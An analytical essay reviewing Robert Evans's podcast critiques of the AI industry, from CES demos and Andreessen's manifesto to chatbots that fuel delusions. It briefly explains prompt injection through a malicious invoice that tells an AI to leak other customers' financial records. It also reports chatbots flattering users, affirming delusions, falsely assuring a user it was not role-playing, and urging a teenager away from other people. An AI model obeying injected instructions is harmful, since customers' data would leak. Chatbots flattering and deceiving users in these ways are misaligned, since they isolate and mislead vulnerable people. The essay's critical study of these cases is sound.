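Many of the consumer products were somebody else's chatbot inside a necklace, a toy or a small robot. In It Could Happen Here's *AI Robot Slaves and other CES Miracles* (2026), Evans says that about 70% of those he tried couldn't answer him sensibly. He blamed the overloaded internet connection in the hall, not the chatbots. But the failures also showed how little the manufacturers had added, so he began asking each company what it had made itself. A translation device that worked entirely offline passed this test. He was also delighted by a transparent sun visor that blocked glare and could turn into a mirror.

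The demonstrations by SoundHound, a voice AI company, gave Evans better evidence about marketing than anything he had heard in 2024. In one, a drive-through restaurant assistant could push whichever drink Coca-Cola wanted to sell. In another, a driver described a strange noise from his car, and the assistant suggested a repair costing about $700, booked him in at a dealership and offered him a test drive of a new car. SoundHound's staff were showing this off to potential clients, so Evans didn't have to infer that the company saw users as people to extract money from.

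Also in 2026, Evans questioned the chief marketing officer of Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax and had agreed to spend $100 million on a partnership with OpenAI. He asked about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that an AI will read. A malicious invoice might, for example, tell the AI to send out other customers' financial records. Evans asked who would be liable. The executive said that Intuit took privacy seriously and was talking to OpenAI about it. When Evans found him afterwards, the executive said he wasn't the right expert.

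Intuit may have had safeguards that the head of marketing didn't know about. Still, someone selling a service that handles people's tax records should be able to say who pays if the records leak. The episode includes a recording of the exchange, so listeners can judge whether Evans was fair.

### Artists, children and other futures

Evans's first objection about creative work concerns pay. He says that artists "have to be plagiarized" so that the industry can reach AGI, and he accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of taking the world's knowledge to sell it back to us. A model can imitate illustrators because it has learned from their pictures. The company that owns the model then sells the imitations to people who might have hired those illustrators, and pays the illustrators nothing.

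The usual objection is that learning a style isn't plagiarism, and that human artists also learn from work they haven't paid for. Evans doesn't answer this in the episode. He could reply that no art student can produce endless cheap substitutes for the work of everyone they studied, but then his complaint would be mainly about who gains and who loses, and "plagiarism" would be the wrong word for it.

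In 2026, Evans heard an employee of the drinks company Diageo say, "You can leverage an artist and create infinite examples of their work." When Evans asked what this meant, the man described whisky bottles that a machine prints in the shop, each with a unique design in one artist's style. Evans assumed that Diageo signs a deal with the artist. If so, the work isn't stolen, but the fee may not make up for the commissions that "infinite examples" might replace. Evans mostly thought this was a small result after the panel's talk of supercharging human creativity.

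Evans mentions children briefly, in a sarcastic list of things people must supposedly put up with on the way to AGI. He says the industry expects children to sit through "hours of procedurally generated slop and lies" on YouTube, but he offers no figures. The worry is reasonable, because small children are bad at noticing when a video is wrong. How serious it is depends on how much of this material they watch and what they take from it.

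He has more to say about the quality of generated writing. In 2026 Davis found an app that could turn an outline of about a thousand words into a trilogy of novels within a day. After hearing the opening of one, Evans said it seemed to rest on the belief that enough description counts as plot. He was probably right about that novel, but defending human authors on the grounds that models write badly is risky because the next model may write better, while the argument about pay doesn't depend on how well models write.

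Evans's most ambitious argument uses "hyperstition", Nick Land's term for how fictions become real. Evans thinks that people escape a bad future by imagining a better one and then building it, and that writers and artists play a special part in the imagining. He suggests that this is partly why the AI industry is going after them. If machines it controls do the imagining, there may be less resistance.

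Evans gives no evidence of this motive, and a simpler explanation is that customers like cheap pictures. But the loss he fears could happen without anyone intending it. If fewer people can make a living writing fiction, fewer will spend years working out what a different society might be like. On the other hand, people who could never draw can now show others the future they imagine, and Evans doesn't weigh that gain against the loss.

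### The capability claims in late 2026

In January 2024 Evans expected AI to be useful in some ways and harmful in others. Even if the benefits outweighed the harms in many fields, he said, it was "not going to be a massive sea change". In his Rolling Stone essay he supported his doubts about AGI with a 2022 paper by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* argues that general intelligence depends on finding new uses for things. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its possible uses. The paper argues that an algorithm can't deal with possibilities that nobody can define in advance, and that current AI research therefore can't produce AGI.

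This has aged badly as a prediction of what AI could do. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms can't find genuinely new moves.

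Roli and his co-authors could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that people chose the problems, so a proof doesn't show a machine finding its own goals in an open-ended world. That may be right, and none of these results alone amounts to AGI. But they would be defending a claim about how organisms differ from machines, while Evans used the paper to cast doubt on the industry's forecasts.

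Evans was still underrating agents in January 2026. He said that "currently none of them can" book a flight or find a restaurant table for seven. Moments later he cited Carnegie Mellon University research in which the best agent failed 70% of office tasks, so it presumably completed some of the others. He also granted that agents worked well enough to support a number of viable businesses. When Davis claimed that language models were no better than a year earlier, Evans corrected him slightly, saying that an average person wouldn't notice the improvement. That may be true of someone looking at talking toys at a trade show, but programmers and mathematicians were in a much better position to notice it.

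His claims about harm and labour don't depend on these. If anything, stronger models make them more pressing, because an AI threatens an illustrator's living more if it can do her job. But to show how much damage AI has done, Evans would need evidence that trade-show reporting can't provide, such as what has happened to illustrators' commissions and pay.

Evans can get evidence about marketing at trade shows, and his reporting on it holds up best. But a self-serving sales pitch can still be true. Evans treats the warning that people will be left behind without AI as a way to frighten them into joining. The Adobe vice president who gave that warning in 2024 plainly had something to sell, but it is also reasonable career advice for a programmer in late 2026.

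## Evans's argument that the AI industry behaves like a cult

Evans set out his case about cults in January 2024, in a Rolling Stone essay called "The Cult of AI", and adapted it for Behind the Bastards' *Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI* (2024). Without the jokes and the trade-show scenes, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many AI enthusiasts have had their plans upset and want something to be certain of.
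2. Promoters promise that AGI will solve the problems that frighten people most, such as disease, war and climate change.
3. They warn that anyone who hesitates will be left behind.
4. They ask everybody to accept some pain along the way.
5. They treat slowing AI down as a grave wrong.
6. Cults recruit and keep members by these methods, so the fandom around AI shows cult dynamics.

Evans supports the first step with the September 11 attacks, the 2008 crash and the recent layoffs of technology workers, who had been told theirs was the safest career. He adds an example from Heller's New Yorker article. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found that fishermen in the Trobriand Islands performed more magic rituals the further out to sea they went. The step is plausible, but people who can't stand AI lived through the same crash and the same layoffs, and Evans has no evidence that enthusiasts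 are more insecure than anyone else.

The third step matters most because the warning creates the fear that joining is supposed to relieve. Evans also sees a commercial reason for it. Venture capital had dried up shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and laptop sales had slumped after the pandemic, so companies put "AI" on their products like a talisman. For the fourth step, he compares technology executives to Keith Raniere. Raniere promised his followers success if they submitted to painful retraining, and his group ended in branding and sex trafficking. Evans says the executives "see money in aping some of his tactics", though he does not equate them with Raniere.

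Evans therefore explains the same behaviour in two ways, as religious fervour and as salesmanship. He thinks the people at the very top of AI companies are mostly "pretty cynical, realistic human beings". Their cynicism is compatible with the comparison to a cult, since a cult leader can be a fraud. But an executive who exaggerates to sell laptops is just advertising unless he has a hold over his customers that they would struggle to break, and people don't lose their friends over which laptop they buy.

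### "A form of murder"

Evans's main evidence of real fervour is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen (2023), who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen begins sentence after sentence with "We believe", says he brings "the good news" and closes with a list of "patron saints". Evans calls this a sort of techno-capitalist Christianity, with AI as the saviour and the market as God.

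Evans is right about the tone, but his claim about God depends on a line in which Andreessen calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". Andreessen is paraphrasing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge no central planner could collect. Many economists would agree with that without regarding the market as a god. Andreessen even defends markets because they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

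Andreessen's line about murder is harder to explain away. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The claim that delay kills people is an ordinary policy argument. If a drug would save 10,000 people a year, delaying it by a year means 10,000 more deaths, and critics of drug regulators have made this point for decades. The word "murder" also accuses people who want to slow AI of guilt, although they usually want to slow it because they think it might kill people. Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause, and someone who expects hurried AI to be lethal could call him a murderer by the same reasoning.

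Evans compares the AI industry to Scientology. The church claims that its teachings, which it calls "tech", will rid the planet of insanity, war and crime. Under a policy known as "fair game", it held that members could injure an enemy of the church or take his property. Evans reasons that if people believe AI will save the world and its opponents are murderers, someone may eventually treat those opponents as fair game too.

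Evans immediately admits that Andreessen proposes nothing of the kind. Andreessen writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and promises to explain to his opponents why their fears are unwarranted. So Evans is predicting what other people might do with the rhetoric. The prediction has some basis, since most people who call abortion murder have never hurt anyone, but a few have killed doctors. Still, Andreessen only has readers, whereas Scientology had a written policy and members it could direct.

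Evans could have made more of how Andreessen treats disagreement. Andreessen says that people "captured" by the wrong ideas suffer from resentment and bitterness, and that techno-optimists must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". Treating doubt as a symptom lets people avoid answering the doubter's arguments. This is a much closer parallel with closed religious groups than a forecast about car crashes.

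Andreessen denies being a utopian and calls his outlook a material philosophy, not a political one. Evans doubted this, and so did Meyer (2023), who rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* without mentioning cults. Max Olson, an admirer who shared the manifesto on Substack, said it was very close to his own beliefs, then asked whether this ideology and e/acc were "slowly moving toward religion status". Andreessen's firm hasn't retreated from the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) with an introduction that presents the essay as a challenge to pessimism about technology.

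### From e/acc to Nick Land

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and expects markets to drive that development. Evans quotes one of its founding documents, which describes accelerationism as capitalism becoming aware of itself. According to the document, nothing matters more than spreading the "light of consciousness" to the stars, the process can't be stopped, and whoever first controls it will have immense power over the future of consciousness.

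These last two claims are hard to reconcile, because supporters of an unstoppable process have little to do. Religious movements have often combined them anyway, since people find it encouraging to work for something that is bound to win. Evans describes the belief as "a god built by atheists who like money a lot". He adds that some supporters would accept human extinction as long as technology carried on, though he doesn't think this is the mainstream view.

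Both e/acc and Andreessen use the term "techno-capital", which Andreessen credits to Nick Land. Evans links the term to Land's racism and hostility to democracy. He is particularly bothered that Andreessen, America's most prominent venture capitalist, tells people to read a man who wrote an essay called "Hyper-Racism".

It is fair to criticise Andreessen for recommending Land without warning, but he reverses Land's idea. In the critic's summary that Evans reads out, Land welcomes a machine intelligence that uses humanity as a host and doesn't care what happens to it. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. His list of saints also includes two of e/acc's pseudonymous leaders, the socialist philosopher Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt. Nobody could agree with all of them, so the list is poor evidence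 that Andreessen shares Land's views on race.

### Musk, Thiel, Yarvin and the rationalists

Evans has covered Curtis Yarvin and Peter Thiel, whom listeners might associate with the same subject, in separate series of Behind the Bastards. *Curtis Yarvin* describes the blogger as "the American philosopher of dictatorship", whose ideas inspired J.D. Vance. *How Peter Thiel Became the Gravedigger of Democracy* describes the investor as a "would-be assassin of democracy" and covers the origins of Palantir, his surveillance company. According to the show, one part describes corporate security staff using Palantir's technology to stalk their girlfriends and each other. Evans returned to Thiel in *Peter Thiel and the Anti-Christ* (2025). Judging by their descriptions, the two 2024 series are about who holds power, and AI is a side issue.

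The AI episode mentions Elon Musk's hope of carrying the light of consciousness into space. Evans, a *Star Trek* fan, doesn't object to this hope, but he doesn't trust capitalism to fulfill it.

These men want different things. Yarvin would replace democracy with something like a chief executive, a theory of government that would work the same way without AI. Musk has likened the unchecked acceleration of AI to creating a "digital God", according to The Irish Times (2025). He signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, then started his own AI company. The same column describes four sold-out lectures about the Antichrist that Thiel gave in San Francisco. In recordings reported by the Washington Post, Thiel imagined the Antichrist as someone who wants to stop science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

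Yudkowsky and Andreessen are on opposite sides of the main dispute about AI. Kushner (2023), in *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids*, found Yudkowsky convinced that humanity is doomed, and many other rationalists want AI slowed. Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the names of what he calls a demoralisation campaign. Evans's 2024 series blurs the difference between the two sides. Its second part, according to the description on Behind the Bastards, is about how "tech weirdos" recreated hell using AI. This evidently refers to Roko's basilisk, which came from a forum full of people afraid of AI.

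One of Evans's listed sources is an article on TESCREAL, an acronym for a bundle of futurist philosophies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Émile Torres, a philosopher who helped coin the term, discusses the bundle in The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, which calls it a cult religion. The groups share some history and expect AI to change everything, but they give opposite instructions about the most important question they face, so the bundle doesn't tell its members what to do as a cult would.

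In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had made the same accusation against the other side, writing that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult. The accusation had some basis, because some people who fear AI also talk about the end of the world and think a delay in stopping could be fatal. If the same checklist fits both the people who want to speed up and the people who want to stop, we can't use it to decide which of them is right about AI.

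Evans's comparison would also count against much of the climate movement, which recruits worried young people and says that delay kills. A movement can have those features and still be correct, so a forecast about AI has to be checked against evidence about the technology. The comparison is more useful as a warning about ways of persuading people, such as frightening them into buying or calling critics murderers, which are objectionable whether or not AGI arrives.

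### Chatbots as accidental cult leaders

In May 2026, Evans returned to the subject of cults with a better-supported argument. Behind the Bastards' *How AI Chatbots Became Cult Leaders* (2026) is about people who lose touch with reality while talking to a chatbot. Evans argues that a chatbot can do much of what a cult leader does to a vulnerable person, even though the chatbot doesn't want anything.

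Evans starts with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a therapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. People readily attribute understanding to a program like this, even though it has none. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

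Modern chatbots have learned from self-help books, conspiracy forums and the writings of actual cults, so when a conversation drifts toward such material, they often produce more of it. They also match the user's tone and tend to agree. In April 2025, ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on past conversations, so it could later treat an idea that a user had only tried out as an established fact. Chatbot makers want people to keep returning. Evans thinks these features together reproduce love bombing, in which a cult showers a recruit with praise and affection. He thinks they also reproduce the promise of secret knowledge and sometimes the advice to trust nobody else.

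The case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, shows what Evans means by a method without intent. The boy told a Character.AI chatbot that he loved only her, and it told him not to entertain romantic interest from other women. A cult leader who says this is trying to isolate a follower. Evans thinks the chatbot was only returning the boy's declaration, but it still pulled him away from other people. His mother sued and the companies settled, so no court has ruled on how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

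Behind the Bastards then discusses Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old who spent 21 days in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it more than once whether it was role-playing, and it assured him that it wasn't. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who reviewed the transcript for the New York Times, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever scene is already under way. By that stage, she suggested, telling Brooks to get some sleep would have disrupted the scene.

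Evans keeps calling chatbots "fancy autocomplete". That undersells what they can do in 2026, but his explanation doesn't depend on the label. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. A very capable system can learn to flatter this way as easily as a crude one.

### The Spiralists

Some users come to believe that they have awakened a conscious being inside their chatbot. Many of them post long, mystical texts about spirals and recursion, and share "seeds", which are prompts meant to awaken other people's chatbots. Evans relies heavily on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a LessWrong post whose author went through hundreds of Reddit accounts or more. Lopez reports trying several seeds and getting similar language about half the time. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that in about 30% of cases the user and the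 chatbot started a larger project, such as a manifesto or a new online community.

News coverage, including a Rolling Stone article, treated Spiralism as a new cult. Evans disagrees, and uses the word more carefully than he did in 2024. He thinks the Spiralists are one example of "a whole family of human reactions to the same stimuli". One person concludes that he has found God in the machine and another that the CIA is after him, but both have been talking to a chatbot that agrees with them, often in very similar phrases.

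Evans also thinks that Lopez, being a rationalist, sees too much intention in the machines, though he allows that he may be reading her unfairly. Her wording gives him some grounds, since she asks what the AIs are "doing with their newly psychotic humans". But parasites don't need intentions, and a tapeworm has none. In the comments, Lopez says that the users' motives have no bearing on whether the personas behave like parasites. Prompts that make people want to post them will spread, whether or not anybody planned it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, tries to work out what this view would predict. Evans prefers to say that excited people are spreading their faith, which could easily be the same process described from the users' side.

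They disagree more about how much to worry about ordinary Spiralists. Lopez found that "psychosis" was the wrong category for most of what she saw, and that many users seemed energised and hopeful. But when she tried to write that most cases were harmless, she found she couldn't honestly do so.

### What the research supports

Evans cites Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, who suggested in 2023 that talking to something that seems human, while knowing that it isn't, might fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis. This was a hypothesis, and much of the evidence since has come from journalists, lawsuits and Reddit. KQED said in an episode about spiritual delusions that there were no clinical studies of the phenomenon yet. In Depresh Mode's *Ep. 227 Maggie Harrison Dupre* (2025), a reporter who has covered many of these cases says only some of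 them reach full psychosis. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) calls for social and computer scientists to jointly study how AI affects different groups of people.

Case reports can show how a delusion developed, but not how often chatbots cause one. Some of the people Evans describes had earlier psychiatric problems, and Brooks was smoking a lot of cannabis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is around 560,000 people. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so a service that large would have many users with such signs even if it had never harmed anyone.

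The part of the mechanism that concerns flattery has firmer support. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments involved ordinary disagreements, not delusions, but they show why a company that wants people to return might end up with a chatbot that flatters them.

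*The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, alleges that OpenAI's safety team flagged the especially flattering version of GPT-4o before its release in April 2025, that test users came back to it more often, and that the company shipped it anyway. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had a motive even though the chatbot did not, which gives Evans something close to the exploitation that his 2024 argument lacked. He instead calls the industry irresponsible, a claim that is easier to support.

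Evans rejects the explanation companies would prefer, that a few bad updates were to blame. He points out that the New York Times fed parts of Brooks's conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had. However, ChatGPT had already helped to build the delusion, so the test can't show that the other models would have started one. Evans also cites a study by Sam Watkins, who tested 17 chatbots and custom agents for their willingness to encourage delusions. Eight did well, though none passed completely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the better ones. Gemini could apparently resist a delusion in one setting and go along with it in another, which suggests that a chatbot's safety depends partly on how far the conversation has already gone.

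Evans concedes that new Spiralist posts have become much rarer since the late summer of 2025. If better models caused the decline, that is evidence, at least in the case of Spiralism, against his view that any chatbot built to hold people's attention will cause such trouble. But the believers may just have stopped posting in public. Evans worries more about the growing number of people who use chatbots as therapists, because they are likely to be distressed already and ready to trust what the chatbot tells them.
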